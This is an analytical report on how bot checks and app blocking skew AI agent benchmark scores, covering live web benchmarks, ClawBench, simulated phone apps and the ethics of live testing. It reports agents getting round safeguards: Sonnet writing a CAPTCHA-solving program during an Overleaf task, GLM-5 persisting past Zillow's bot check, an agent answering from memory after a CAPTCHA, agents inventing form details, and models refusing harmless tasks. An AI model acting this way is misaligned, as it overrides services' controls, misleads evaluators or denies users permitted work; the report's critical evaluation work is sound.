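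Of the 94 domains tested in *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026), 61 had no significant bot detection, 24 had basic rate limits, and nine had a firewall from Cloudflare or a similar company. About a third therefore had some protection, but that share can't be generalised to all websites. The researchers were testing Unbrowse, a tool made by Tham's company, and they chose domains for which it had already learned how to retrieve information. Unbrowse worked on all 94. The researchers acknowledge that the set may favour permissive sites and that they didn't test any that block all traffic from outside a browser. The figures therefore have the same selection bias as benchmarks that leave out protected apps, so they are little help in correcting it.

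These figures all describe websites. The closest figure for phone apps is the 13% to 50% of SPA-Bench's list that ProBench may have dropped because of anti-automation mechanisms.

Readers can still try several values of *p* to see how much it affects overall success. For an agent that scores 70% in open apps, overall success is between 63% and 73% if *p* is 10%, and between 55% and 76% if *p* is 21%. The true *p* for shopping or banking tasks could be higher than 21%.

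### What a benchmark needs to publish

Testers could replace much of this guesswork with counts they already have. Web researchers rarely publish them: of 81 studies that Gundelach and colleagues reviewed, 83% didn't discuss blocking at all, and only 5% gave a rate. To calculate the bounds, readers need four numbers:

- **Wanted tasks:** how many tasks the benchmark would contain if no app blocked agents
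- **Completed tasks:** how many of them the agent completed
- **Blocked tasks:** how many it attempted but couldn't finish because the app refused it
- **Untested tasks:** how many the testers never ran because they had dropped the app

The lower bound is the number of completed tasks divided by the number of wanted tasks. The upper bound also counts the untested tasks as completed. In the 100-task example, 49 completed and 30 untested tasks give bounds of 49% and 79%.

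Blocked tasks count as failures in both bounds, because the testers saw the outcome. If the testers suspect that an app blocked only their network or test phone, they should treat those tasks as untested when estimating what other users would experience.

Testers who drop apps before writing any tasks won't have exact numbers for the first and last items, but they can publish the original list of apps and estimate how many tasks they would have written for each one. To reweight the results, readers also need the counts for each category of app. To calculate the margin of error, they need the number of apps as well as tasks, and ideally the results for each app.

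## Measured effects on agents' scores

Few testers publish enough counts to show how much blocking changes a score. The most direct comparison is in the supplement to *Back to Basics*, the University of Utah paper from October 2026. The Utah team scored one agent on every task in two live benchmarks, then again after removing some tasks, many of them on sites that had blocked the agent.

### The same agent with and without the removed tasks

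The agent uses Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. One copy of the model plans the task and hands each step to another copy that the team trained for that kind of step, such as dragging an object. The paper's main results come from a different version, but the team ran only this one on the full benchmarks.

The paper gives the success rates as percentages, from which the number of completed tasks follows:

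| Tasks | Number | Completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, full set | 643 | 388 | 60.3% |
| WebVoyager, removed tasks | 107 | 17 | 15.9% |
| WebVoyager, remaining tasks | 536 | 371 | 69.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, full set | 300 | 77 | 25.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web, removed tasks | 20 | 4 | 20.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web, remaining tasks | 280 | 73 | 26.1% |

The team separately reports 17 successes among the removed WebVoyager tasks, and this count is exactly consistent with the two percentages. Both scores therefore seem to come from a single run, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference.

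The WebVoyager score rose by almost nine points when the team removed 107 tasks, but only part of the rise is due to blocking. Other researchers had already treated 48 of those tasks as impossible. Another 43 were on Cambridge Dictionary, which had blocked the team's network with a security check. The last 16 had outdated wording from 2023 and 2024.

The paper doesn't divide the 17 successes among these groups, but the dictionary's share of the rise can't vary much. Over two runs, about 80 of the 86 attempts on the dictionary ended with the agent reporting the check. If none of those 80 passed, the agent completed at most six of the 43 dictionary tasks in the scored run. Removing only the dictionary would then have raised the score from 60.3% to between 63.7% and 64.7%.

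The order of removal also matters, because each removal leaves a smaller set for the next. Removing the dictionary last would have added 4.1 to 5.1 points. Blocking by this one site therefore explains roughly three to five of the nine points. Some of the 48 "impossible" tasks may also have been on sites that blocked agents, but the supplement doesn't give a reason for each one.

### Why Online-Mind2Web hardly changed

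Nobody had published a list of impossible tasks for Online-Mind2Web, so the Utah team removed only the nine sites that had blocked at least half of the agent's attempts. The counts combine two runs of the benchmark:

| Website | Tasks | Attempts that ended at a check |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | 4 | 8 of 8 |
| BoardGameGeek, CVS, Kaggle, SourceForge and Uniqlo | 1 each | 2 of 2 each |
| Target | 2 | 3 of 4 |
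| Drugs.com | 8 | 9 of 16 |
| Phys.org | 1 | 1 of 2 |

These sites stopped 31 of 40 attempts. On the other sites, the agent reported a check in five of 560 attempts, all on apartments.com. The overall block rate was 36 in 600, or 6%.

Tasks on the blocked sites made up 6.7% of both benchmarks (43 of 643 in WebVoyager and 20 of 300 in Online-Mind2Web). Removing them raised the WebVoyager score by several points but the Online-Mind2Web score by only 0.4, mainly because the agent was much worse at Online-Mind2Web. It completed only about a quarter of that benchmark's tasks on sites that didn't block it, so blocking could lower its score only slightly. Even if it had failed all 20 tasks on the blocked sites, its score on the full set would have been 24.3%, less than two points below the filtered score.

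It also completed four of those 20 tasks because some of the sites did not always block it. Its success rate on the removed tasks was therefore close to its rate on the rest, so removing them had little effect on its overall score.

The 0.4 points probably understate how much blocking lowered the agent's score. Only nine of the 40 attempts on these sites ended without a reported check. If all four successes came from those nine, the agent completed at least 44% of the tasks it could attempt there, compared with 26% elsewhere. At 44%, it would have completed about nine of the 20 tasks without any blocks, and its score on the full set would have been about 27.3% instead of 25.7%. The sample is too small to rely on, but it shows how removing blocked tasks can understate the effect of blocking if those tasks were easier than average.

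Bot detection could lower a stronger agent's score by more. An agent that completed 97% of the 280 tasks the Utah team kept and none of the 20 it removed would score 90.5% on the full set. In July 2026, the highest Online-Mind2Web score on a leaderboard run by Steel.dev, which sells browser services for agents, was 97.0%. If that score covers all 300 tasks, the top agent failed only nine, so it passed at least 11 of the 20 removed tasks. Its network or browser may have triggered fewer checks, or the judge that scored it may have been more lenient.

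The Utah counts depend on the agent reporting a check in its final answer, so they would miss an agent that ran out of steps on a page that never finished loading. Automatic counts can also miss blocks, because a server may send a bot check with the same status code as an ordinary page. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) examines such responses, which studies based on status codes count as successes.

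Sometimes an agent is blocked but answers anyway, which hides the block. An early version of *WebFovea*, an agent that works from screenshots, encountered a CAPTCHA and then answered from memory. If such an answer happened to be right, a judge that checked only the answer would record a success.

### Tasks that change something

Most tasks in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web involve finding information. *ClawBench*, published in April 2026, tests whether agents can make purchases, book appointments and apply for jobs. It has 153 tasks on 144 live services, and its software blocks the final request from reaching the service.

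*ClawBench* first tested eight models using OpenClaw as the harness, the software that connects a model to the browser. Its README also has results for six models with another harness, Hermes. Those results are probably from around May 2026, because the project added Hermes on April 25 and the README's latest news item is from May 20.

| Model | Success with OpenClaw, April 2026 | Success with Hermes, around May 2026 |
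|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | Not reported |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | Not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Not reported | 24.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Not reported | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | Not reported |

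Under the scoring rules, an agent that meets a CAPTCHA has to attempt it, and fails the task if it can't get through. But if a sign-up form requires a phone number, the agent can pass by completing everything before that step correctly, so phone checks don't lower the success rate.

### How many failures involved a bot check

To find out why runs failed, the researchers read the records of 38 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs with OpenClaw, including 26 failures. They gave some failures more than one label:

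| What went wrong | Failures (of 26) |
|---|---|
| A bot check blocked the agent | 8 |
| The agent stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| The agent chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| The agent repeated actions without progress | 3 |
| The agent made up details for a form | 2 |

Bot checks accounted for 31% of the failures, more than any other problem. The researchers call them the dominant blocker on live sites, but more than two-thirds of the failures didn't have this label. The sample is so small that the true share could be from about 17% to 50%, even if the runs were chosen at random. The researchers say the sample was spread across the benchmark's eight main categories, but they don't say how they picked runs within each one.

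Sonnet failed 102 of the 153 tasks. If bot checks played a part in 31% of those failures, they affected about 31 tasks, and excluding those tasks would raise Sonnet's score from 33% to about 42%. Using the wider range for that share gives a score between about 38% and 50%. The true effect could be larger if bot checks also caused some of the login failures, or smaller if Sonnet would have failed the blocked tasks at a higher rate than the others even without the checks.

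The researchers also looked at 40 tasks that were hard for every model and found bot checks on Instacart, Zillow, Indeed, ZipRecruiter, the car-rental company Sixt and the design tool RoomSketcher. Other services, including Asana and Crunchyroll, stopped agents near the end of a task by requiring a one-time code, a confirmed email address or billing details.

Sonnet completed 62% of the shopping tasks but none of the eight job-search tasks. Two of the six services with bot checks are job sites. Job applications also involve long forms, so blocking may not be the only reason for the difference.

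In one run on Zillow, GLM-5 had to find a one-bedroom flat in central Toronto for less than $3,500 a month and apply to rent it. Zillow required it to press and hold a button to show that it was human. GLM-5 identified the check but failed it several times, then moved to another rental site, viewit.ca. There it typed a search and stopped, having spent nearly 12 minutes on the task without applying for a flat.

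The automatic record of how each run ended listed this one as idle, so it wouldn't have identified the block. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle in 131 of its 153 runs, and GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit in 69. Some of these runs may have begun with a bot check, but someone would have to read the records to tell how many.

### Other reasons for the low scores

*ClawBench* contrasts its results with the much higher scores that similar models get on OSWorld and WebArena, which run in controlled environments. It concludes that success on those benchmarks doesn't carry over to everyday tasks on live sites. That seems right for the agents tested, but bot detection is only one of several possible reasons.

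Using the Hermes harness instead of OpenClaw raised Sonnet's score by almost 24 points and GPT-5.4's by 19 points on the same 153 tasks. Random variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large, because the project found that two runs of the same model on a newer version of the benchmark gave results within two points of each other.

GPT-5.4 often gave up almost immediately when run with OpenClaw. At least half of its runs sent no web requests, so no website could have blocked them. Its 6.5% score is therefore poor evidence of how services treat agents.

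Part of the gain from Hermes could still come from fewer blocked runs. When Fayolle and colleagues tested agents on their own websites, the same defence stopped some combinations of tool and model but not others. Measuring this effect on the gain in *ClawBench* would require labelling which runs were blocked under each harness.

Agents can also fail these tasks without being detected as bots. The tasks are harder than looking something up, since an agent may have to read a CV, copy the right details into a long form and correct any entries that the site rejects. Most of the models often reached the last confirmation step but didn't submit. The paper also attributes some failures to safety refusals, in which a model declines a harmless task because it has real consequences.

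New accounts probably made the tasks harder too. Every run began with an empty browser history and a new email address, so the agent often had to sign up before it could start. A person's own agent might use an account that the person has had for years.

Other choices made the benchmark easier. The researchers left out tasks that required a phone code or a government ID check, as well as paid subscriptions and sites restricted to certain countries. The success rates therefore don't cover some of the services where an agent would be most likely to get stuck.

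A person completed each of the benchmark's 153 tasks in the same recording environment, usually in less than five minutes. This control makes it unlikely that the test browser alone was enough to lock everyone out, although the person may have had to pass some checks by hand.

The agents behaved differently from people in that browser. They typed with gaps of 3 to 16 milliseconds between keys, compared with about 200 for people, and they didn't move the mouse between clicks. Services could have used these signs to identify the agents, but the researchers didn't test whether any did.

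Some bot detection occurs even in the controlled benchmarks. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (November 2026) left out one of OSWorld's 369 tasks because Tripadvisor blocked automated access, and eight more because of problems with Google accounts in the test environment. A single blocked task can change an OSWorld score by at most about 0.3 points, so blocking has much less effect there than it seems to have on *ClawBench*.

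### Results for newer models

The 33.3% from April 2026 is still widely quoted as the top *ClawBench* score. Steel.dev listed it in July, and the *ClawBench* README repeats it, although the README also lists a score of 61.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The older figure comes from one harness, so it doesn't by itself show what agents can't do.

The README also has results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but on the second version of the benchmark, which *ClawBench* describes as 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms. Opus 4.7 reached the correct final request in 54.6% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 45.4%. A second model then judged whether the request's details matched the instructions. When it accepted ambiguous details as correct, Opus 4.7 scored 44.6% and GPT-5.5 35.4%. When it counted them as errors, they scored 24.6% and 18.5%.

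These results also date from around May 2026. The tasks and scoring rules differ from those of the first version, so the scores don't show whether agents improved. The results table has no column for blocked runs either. There don't seem to be any published *ClawBench* scores for the leading models of late 2026, which may be better at the tasks but could still meet the same refusals.

### Block rates for websites and phone apps

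The Utah table is unusual in giving block rates for named websites. *ClawBench* can't provide reliable ones because it has only slightly more tasks than services, so each model runs only once per harness on most services.

On Online-Mind2Web, the BrowserForge researchers reported nine blocked runs in 100 (9%), similar to the Utah team's 36 in 600 (6%). The two teams used different agents and networks, and neither rate would necessarily apply to purchases or bank transfers.

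No published study appears to report how often each phone app blocks an agent. ProBench's exclusions show which apps its builders avoided, and the Doubao list shows which developers refused one company's assistant, but neither gives the number of attempts or blocks. *APPSim-Bench* has 557 phone tasks but uses simulated apps, so it can't measure how often real apps block agents.

Figures from websites are a poor substitute for figures from apps. A phone app can check the device and block screenshots, which a website usually can't do. But an agent on its owner's phone may use an established account and a home internet connection, which could make it look less suspicious than a browser in a laboratory.

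### Measuring the cost of a block

Removing blocked tasks and recalculating the score, as the Utah team did, can show exactly how much the published score depends on those tasks, but not whether the agent would have completed them without the block. Reading the records of failed runs, as the *ClawBench* team did, can show where an agent got stuck. But an agent that fails at a CAPTCHA might also have filled in the next form incorrectly.

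To measure directly how much blocking lowers an agent's score, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without bot detection. Fayolle and colleagues could do this on the websites they had built, but they used a short form, which gives little evidence of how often an agent could finish a real order once it got past bot detection.

Only the company that runs a real shopping or delivery app could test how its bot checks affect an agent's success rate, or allow someone else to. It could let a known agent skip the checks on half of the runs, chosen at random, and apply them as usual on the rest. The difference in success rates would be the effect of the checks on that agent in that app.

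## Simulated apps and real phones as substitutes

Few companies are likely to switch off their bot checks for researchers, so most testers who want to include popular apps have to use a substitute. They can build a copy of the app that never blocks the agent, or run the real app on a real phone, where it is less likely to block the agent.

### Building a simulated app

*APPSim-Bench* has 283 tasks in copies of nine Chinese apps and 274 in copies of eight English ones. The originals include WeChat, Ele.me, Instagram and Booking.com, which other benchmarks have dropped or which have refused at least one agent. To find realistic tasks, the researchers asked 15 volunteers what they do on their phones. They then built each app in four steps:

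1. They chose the data that the tasks need. A user in the WeChat copy has a name, a picture and a status, but no record of their last login or device.
2. They planned the screens and the routes between them. The WeChat copy has the same four main tabs as the original, with only the pages below them that the tasks need.
3. Coding agents wrote the app from these plans and from screenshots of the original. Developers then ran the result and corrected it.
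4. They made the app record any change that matters to a task, such as a sent message or a new order.

After a run, a program looks for the right order in these records. If the task was to find a price, the program instead compares the agent's answer with the known price. Reviewers tested these checks by completing some tasks correctly and failing others on purpose, and found no wrong verdicts.

Coding agents make it fairly quick to build a simulated app. The Uber Eats copy has ten pages and took two hours and 22 minutes to build, including 23 rounds of human correction.

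Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used coding agents for more of the work of building their benchmark, *ScaleWoB*, which has 120 tasks in 63 simulated phone apps. Each app is a web page with no server behind it. A coding agent writes a description of the app, builds it, reviews the result and repeats the cycle, which it did 15 times for a copy of the video service iQIYI. It then adds more data, the tasks and a program to check each task. Another agent attempts the tasks, and people examine its failures to see whether the agent or the simulated app caused them. The finished pages provide only screenshots, so they can't test agents that need a text list of what is on the screen.

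The University of Utah team built MiniWeb, a set of 65 invented websites, for *Back to Basics*. The sites include shops, maps and other familiar services, but most have no single original to compare them with. The team designed them around 37 basic interactions, such as setting a filter or dragging an object, and combined these into 369 tasks. Each interaction is judged separately, so the team can see which part of a task went wrong. Six people, each working eight hours a week, built the sites in about a month, or roughly three hours per site. Writing and recording the tasks took another three months.

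### What a copy keeps and what it loses

A good copy keeps the original app's layout and the steps needed to complete a task. To test how realistic its apps looked, *APPSim-Bench* showed seven people matching screens from real and simulated apps and asked which were real. They couldn't decide in 46% of 510 comparisons, and when they did choose, they mistook the copy for the real app 19% of the time. With sequences of screens, they couldn't decide in 36% of 255 comparisons and chose the copy in 15% of the rest. The copies therefore look similar to the originals, but people who thought they could see a difference were usually right.

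The copies leave out pages that no task needs, and an agent that tries to open one sees a notice that the page is under development. The agent can tell from the notice that it has gone the wrong way, a hint it wouldn't get in a real app. The researchers checked 654 runs by three agents and found 28, or 4.3%, in which the agent saw such a notice and still succeeded. Even if the notice caused all of those successes, it would have raised the average score by only about four points.

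The features missing from a copy matter more for predicting overall success. The *APPSim-Bench* apps leave out live feeds, personal recommendations, network delays and the long histories that real accounts build up. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone with 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps, and they note that it doesn't reproduce fraud checks or changes in company policy unless someone adds them. A copy also doesn't need to ask for a login code or log the agent out. A success rate on copies therefore estimates reachable success, even if every original is a protected app.

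Copies of apps also usually lack pop-ups, which can make tasks much harder for agents. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real phones with added disruptions. The best agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed about 60% of tasks when the disruption was a slow page, a repeated action or an action that the phone ignored, but only 42% when it was a pop-up that the agent had to close. Newer agents may handle pop-ups better, but a copy without pop-ups can't be used to test this.

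Besides being repeatable, copies let an agent pay for something or delete an account without doing any harm, whereas live benchmarks usually have to stop before that point. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 64% of its attempts at seven payment tasks in *MobileGym*. This helps show whether the model can operate a payment screen, but a real payment service might first ask the owner to confirm their identity.

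Testers can also compare all of a simulated phone's data before and after a run to find changes unrelated to the task. In *MobileGym*, between 4.7% and 14.5% of runs made such changes, depending on the model. A judge looking at screenshots of a live app could easily miss one, such as an extra message sent to the wrong person.

Even a benchmark that uses copies of apps can leave out tasks that real apps would block. Liu and colleagues collected 260 requests from 86 people, then removed those that needed permissions an agent couldn't get or nonexistent connections between platforms. This is reasonable for a test of ability, but the remaining tasks are not a fair sample of what people asked for.

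### Do scores on copies predict scores on the originals?

No one seems to have published a correlation between agents' success rates on simulated apps and their success rates on the same tasks in the original apps. *APPSim-Bench* tested 19 agents on its simulated apps and says that real-world studies are still needed. Other teams have made smaller comparisons.

Liu and colleagues tested five agents on their copies and on 20 similar tasks in 17 real apps, including Instagram, TikTok, eBay and Booking.com. They report that the agents ranked in the same order on both, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the real-app order were random. But the agents' scores on the copies ranged from 9% to 43%, so most reasonable tests would have ranked the best above the worst. The top two were less than four points apart on the copies, which is smaller than the five points a single task is worth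 in the real-app test.

The order of the agents is also weak evidence of how often real apps blocked them. If real apps had blocked every agent on a quarter of the tasks, all the scores would have fallen, but the order might have stayed the same. The real-app scores appear only in a chart, and there is no count of blocked runs. Most of the 20 tasks involve searching, reading or liking posts, and none involves a payment.

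Wu, Hao and colleagues provide better numbers, although for only one model. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct in their simulator and tested it before and after training, both there and on a real Redmi phone:

| 59 selected tasks | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated apps | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 points |
| Real phone | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 points |

The success rates were close both before and after training, and 95% of the gain carried over to the phone. This is good evidence that the copies are similar enough to the originals for the model to use what it learned on the real apps. The simulated scores are averages of four runs and the phone scores come from one, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

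However, the researchers chose the tasks by their results in the simulator. Of 256 tasks, they set aside 189 that the model nearly always failed there, both before and after training. They dropped eight of the remaining 67 because they couldn't reproduce the account's state on the phone or because the action was irreversible. A real app might well require extra checks for those eight tasks. On the full set of 256, training raised the simulated score by only 12.8 points, from 9.4% to 22.2%.

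The model tried 15 of the 189 hard tasks on the phone and failed all of them, both before and after training. This fits the simulator's results, but with so few tasks, the true success rate on the hard ones could be as high as about 18%.

In *Back to Basics*, the Utah team got mixed results from training Qwen3.5-4B on about 3,100 short examples of single interactions from MiniWeb. The model's success on single interactions rose by 24.9 points on synthetic sites it hadn't seen in training, but its score on full tasks on those sites rose only from 38.7% to 39.2%. On the live benchmark WebVoyager, where it had a smaller action budget, its score fell from 45.5% to 32.8%.

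The team then paired the trained model with an untrained planner, and the combination gained 19.4 points on unseen MiniWeb sites, 16.1 on Online-Mind2Web and 20.0 on WebVoyager. The live scores exclude sites that had blocked many of the team's runs, so they too are closer to measuring success on sites the agent could reach.

Results on the synthetic sites correctly predicted that the combined agent would improve on live ones, but not that the single agent's score would fall by almost 13 points. The action budget may have affected the single agent's result, but a developer who tested only on MiniWeb would have concluded that the training did no harm.

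Different sets of simulated apps can also rank the same models differently. Gemini 3 Pro beats ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 by about 50% to 32% in *APPSim-Bench*, but trails it by 39% to 43% in *ScaleWoB*. Only the second gap is small enough to be chance. The tasks and instructions also differed between the two, and either could explain the different rankings. A higher score on one set is therefore weak evidence that a model would do better on real apps in general.

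### Real apps on real phones

Wu, Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the phone maker Xiaomi, wrote 1,080 tasks for 80 Chinese apps and ran them on real phones. Of the tasks, 310 repeat earlier ones with added disruptions. Twelve of the apps are the most popular in their categories, and the other 68 are less common. They included apps that require a login, which many earlier benchmarks had avoided.

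The researchers had a second agent undo the tested agent's changes, which saved doing it by hand, and gave it detailed instructions for 255 resets. After each round of testing, it might empty the cart or turn off a display mode for older users. People who checked the resets found that more than 90% worked in every group of tasks, but about 14 still failed per round. After a failed reset, a later agent could find a task already done or an app in an unexpected state.

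Some actions can't be undone, such as checking in to an app for the day. In these cases, the researchers accept either a tap on the check-in button or a screen showing that the user has already checked in. This keeps the task usable, but an agent could pass because an earlier agent had already checked in.

The scoring has no category for blocked runs. Each run counts as a success, stopping too early, continuing too long after finishing, or a general failure. A blocked run would presumably count as stopping too early or as a general failure, so the reported success rate should be close to the agents' overall success rate with these apps, phones and accounts. But readers can't tell how many of the unsuccessful runs were due to blocking.

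Real apps also aren't always harder than copies. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 50% of the 1,080 tasks on real phones, but only 31% of the tasks in the Chinese copies in *APPSim-Bench*. The tasks and step limits were different, so this doesn't measure the effect of copying an app. Still, a score on copies isn't necessarily too high just because copies never block the agent.

### Tests by a company that makes phones

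vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent trained and tested on hundreds of real phones. Vivo makes phones, so it has a commercial interest in the agent's success as well as unusual access to devices. The lab argues that simulated environments can't reproduce many of the conditions that make agents fail in practice, including CAPTCHAs, risk checks, account problems and pop-up advertisements.

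The phones have current apps and signed-in accounts. During training, a safety system blocks actions that involve money, private data or prohibited content. The agent learns to return control to the user when it meets a CAPTCHA or is about to make a payment. To teach it this and similar behaviour, the lab collected about 5,000 examples of situations such as expired logins and payment checks.

Vivo's basic test covers 36 of the 50 most installed apps. This is broad coverage for a test on real phones, but it doesn't show how often those apps blocked the agent. If something in the environment breaks a run, the lab repeats it instead of scoring it. If this includes runs that an app blocked, those blocks may not lower the score at all.

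BlueLM-GUI scored 87.4 on the lab's own benchmark, 5.1 points ahead of the best closed model. That benchmark also includes requests that the agent should refuse or ask about, so the score isn't just the share of tasks it completed. An agent that stops before a payment and asks the user to take over may have done what the lab wanted, but the user still has to finish the purchase.

Blocked actions can also disappear from the training data. The lab keeps a map of the pages its phones can reach, and when an error in the environment breaks a route, the lab stops generating tasks that use it until the route works again. The lab also tried to avoid triggering apps' risk checks while collecting training data automatically, so its phones may have been blocked less often than an ordinary user's agent would be.

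### The cost of each approach

Simulated apps use much less memory and start much faster than emulators. Wu, Hao and colleagues ran 256 copies of their simulated phone on one server and finished a 256-task test in about six minutes. Each copy used about 400 megabytes of memory and started in three seconds. An AndroidWorld emulator they measured used about 4.5 gigabytes and took 78 seconds to start.

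Real phones are slower because the testers have to wait for real apps. In *MobileBench-OL*, the system waits three seconds after every action. Even if an agent took the shortest route through all 1,080 tasks, it would make about 7,000 actions, and the waits alone would take almost six hours on one phone. The time the model needs to choose each action and the 255 resets would add to that.

More phones would shorten the test. Vivo can spread the work over hundreds of phones that it makes itself, but a university laboratory would have to buy them and find enough accounts. Neither phone-based project reports its total cost.

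Someone has to update a copied app when the original changes, but scoring rules for real apps can also become outdated. Wu, Hao and colleagues criticise the rules in *MobileBench-OL*, which look for particular text and buttons, because a small update or an unexpected pop-up could break them. *MobileBench-OL* reports that people who checked the automatic verdicts for its best agent found 97.5% correct, but this check doesn't show whether the rules still work after later updates.

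### Barriers that remain on a real phone

An unmodified phone can pass the attestation and emulator checks that stop a virtual one, but an app can still block screenshots, treat a new account as suspicious or detect taps that look automated. Vivo cites a page in the social app Xiaohongshu that may block screenshots as part of its risk controls.

Running an agent on a real phone doesn't prevent blocking when the app's company objects to the agent itself. The clearest evidence is ByteDance's Doubao assistant, which runs on real phones but has been blocked from more than 150 apps.

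Results from a phone maker's agent may also not apply to other agents, because the maker can build its agent into the operating system, while an outside developer has to rely on the permissions the system offers.

### Choosing a test

The right substitute depends on what the testers want to know:

| Test | Question it can answer | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated app | Can the agent do the task if nothing blocks it? | How often the real app would block it |
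| Simulated app with an added login check or refusal | Does the agent notice the problem and ask for help? | How often the problem occurs |
| Real app on a real phone, with blocked runs repeated or removed | Can the agent cope with real screens and changing content? | How often a user would be left without a result |
| Real app on an ordinary user's type of phone and account, with blocked runs counted as failures | How often does the agent finish the task? | Results for other phones, accounts and dates |

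Testers could also combine simulated apps with real phones. Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks in simulated apps, and in a trial of the same tasks on ordinary phones, the real apps block 25% of runs. If the real apps are as likely to block easy tasks as hard ones, and the simulated apps are otherwise accurate, the agent would complete about 45% of tasks in the real apps. Testers could then check a sample of the unblocked runs by hand to see whether the agent completes about 60% of them.

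## Ethics and law of testing on protected services

A test on a live service involves people who haven't agreed to take part. The company may have refused automated visitors, and its other customers usually don't know about the test. Testers who want to measure overall success therefore have to decide whether to run the test at all.

### Who a live test can harm

If an agent completes a test order in a food-delivery app, a restaurant may cook a meal that nobody wants. A false job application wastes a recruiter's time, and test accounts distort the figures a company uses to run its business.

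Extra traffic is a smaller concern in a benchmark of ordinary size. The first *ClawBench* study tested eight models in 1,224 runs on 144 services, an average of 8.5 runs per service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a median of 710 web requests per run, compared with 777 for a person doing the same tasks. Training an agent on live services could take far more runs and create much more traffic.

Testing can also harm other users. An agent that reaches the payment page may hold a concert seat or hotel room that a real customer wants, and a false review can mislead shoppers. In social and messaging apps, the agent's screenshots may include messages from people who never agreed to the test, a privacy problem that Signal's screenshot block addresses. A laboratory that publishes its recordings could expose those messages to many more people.

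Testers risk losing their accounts. This matters most when volunteers lend their own, because they could lose their contacts or past purchases. *ClawBench* avoids this risk to volunteers by using an invented person with a CV, new email addresses and a fake credit card, but this gives the services false information, which their terms often forbid.

### How ClawBench blocks the final request

*ClawBench* lets an agent do everything in a task except the last, irreversible step:

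1. A person completes the task and identifies the web request that would commit it, such as the one that places an order. The person records the request's address pattern, its type and the details it must contain.
2. While the agent works, a program monitors the requests leaving the browser.
3. If a request matches the pattern, the program saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the service. Other requests go through as usual.
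4. A model acting as judge compares the saved contents with those from the person's run.

In a validation study, the program blocked the chosen request in all 153 human runs and never blocked ordinary navigation. The program therefore works when someone takes the expected route, but agents often take a different one.

Only 111 of the 1,224 agent runs triggered the block, but the published success rates imply that about 215 runs passed, so at least 104 passed without triggering it. Many of these may have stopped at a phone check, which the scoring rules allow, or the judge may have passed them by mistake. But some agents could have finished the task through a request that the program didn't recognise. The paper doesn't break these runs down.

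The researchers did check 177,687 other requests that could have changed something on a server:

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Tracking and advertising by other companies | 57.1% |
| Network security checks, and requests that only fetch data | 41.5% |
| Login and authentication | 0.7% |
| Shopping carts and browsing sessions | 0.2% |
| Checks on form entries | 0.2% |
| Requests containing words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" | 0.26% |

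They inspected the 464 requests in the last row and found none that completed an irreversible action. This makes large numbers of accidental orders unlikely, but a word search could miss a request with unusual wording.

The block may also fail if an agent switches to another service. Some agents moved from Uber Eats to DoorDash, and in one run a rental application on Zillow turned into a contact message on viewit.ca. The paper doesn't say whether anyone received the message, but a pattern written for Zillow's application form wouldn't have matched it.

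The program can also react too early. In a task on the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Sonnet put the right products in the cart and began to fill in the address. The shop's software then sent a preliminary request that matched the program's pattern, even though several fields were empty. The recording ends while Sonnet is typing the street name, and the paper counts this as a failure to submit the order. Since an interception can end a run, the program may have stopped Sonnet before it could finish.

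Even when the block works perfectly, the earlier steps have effects. Agents create accounts, and the tracking requests in the table sent advertising and analytics companies data about a nonexistent customer. The researchers acknowledge that the safeguard doesn't prevent all side effects of browsing. They excluded tasks with several irreversible steps, so the benchmark can't test, for example, whether an agent can place an order and then cancel it.

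### Should agents try to pass human checks?

One argument for having agents pass bot checks is that someone who may order dinner by hand can reasonably ask software to do it, especially if a disability makes the app hard to use. Many checks exist to stop fraud and scraping, and an agent that always gives up at one would be of little use to an honest customer. *ClawBench* concludes that agents need more human-like ways of interacting, and other researchers have proposed phone agents that imitate how people touch the screen.

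Others regard a bot check as a refusal that an agent should respect. Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI consider it ethically problematic to expect agents to solve CAPTCHAs, so their benchmark lets a person solve them. The Utah team's policy is never to solve them. An agent that learns to defeat checks for an honest customer could also defeat them for a ticket tout, which would make it harder for the service to protect its other users.

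The first argument is a good reason to include services with checks, because leaving them out would overstate how often agents succeed. But testers don't have to reward an agent for getting past a check. They can record that the check stopped the run and count the task as a failure in the overall success rate.

*ClawBench* rewards agents for solving CAPTCHAs, because an agent that solves one can go on to pass the task, while one that stops and tells the user fails. Yet the project's ethics statement says that nobody should use its materials to bypass anti-bot systems or terms of service. A developer who trained an agent to maximise its benchmark score would be encouraging it to bypass anti-bot systems.

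Agents already try to get past bot detection. In a task on the document editor Overleaf, Sonnet spent part of its time writing a program to solve a CAPTCHA instead of working on the document. GLM-5 noted that Zillow's check was meant to detect and block automated visitors, but kept trying to pass it.

Benchmarks would do better to record "stopped at a check" as a separate outcome and not pass an agent that gets through by pretending to be human. *ClawBench* is more lenient with phone checks and passes an agent that has done everything correctly up to that point. That rule would be too lenient for CAPTCHAs, which may appear on the first page, before the agent has done any work.

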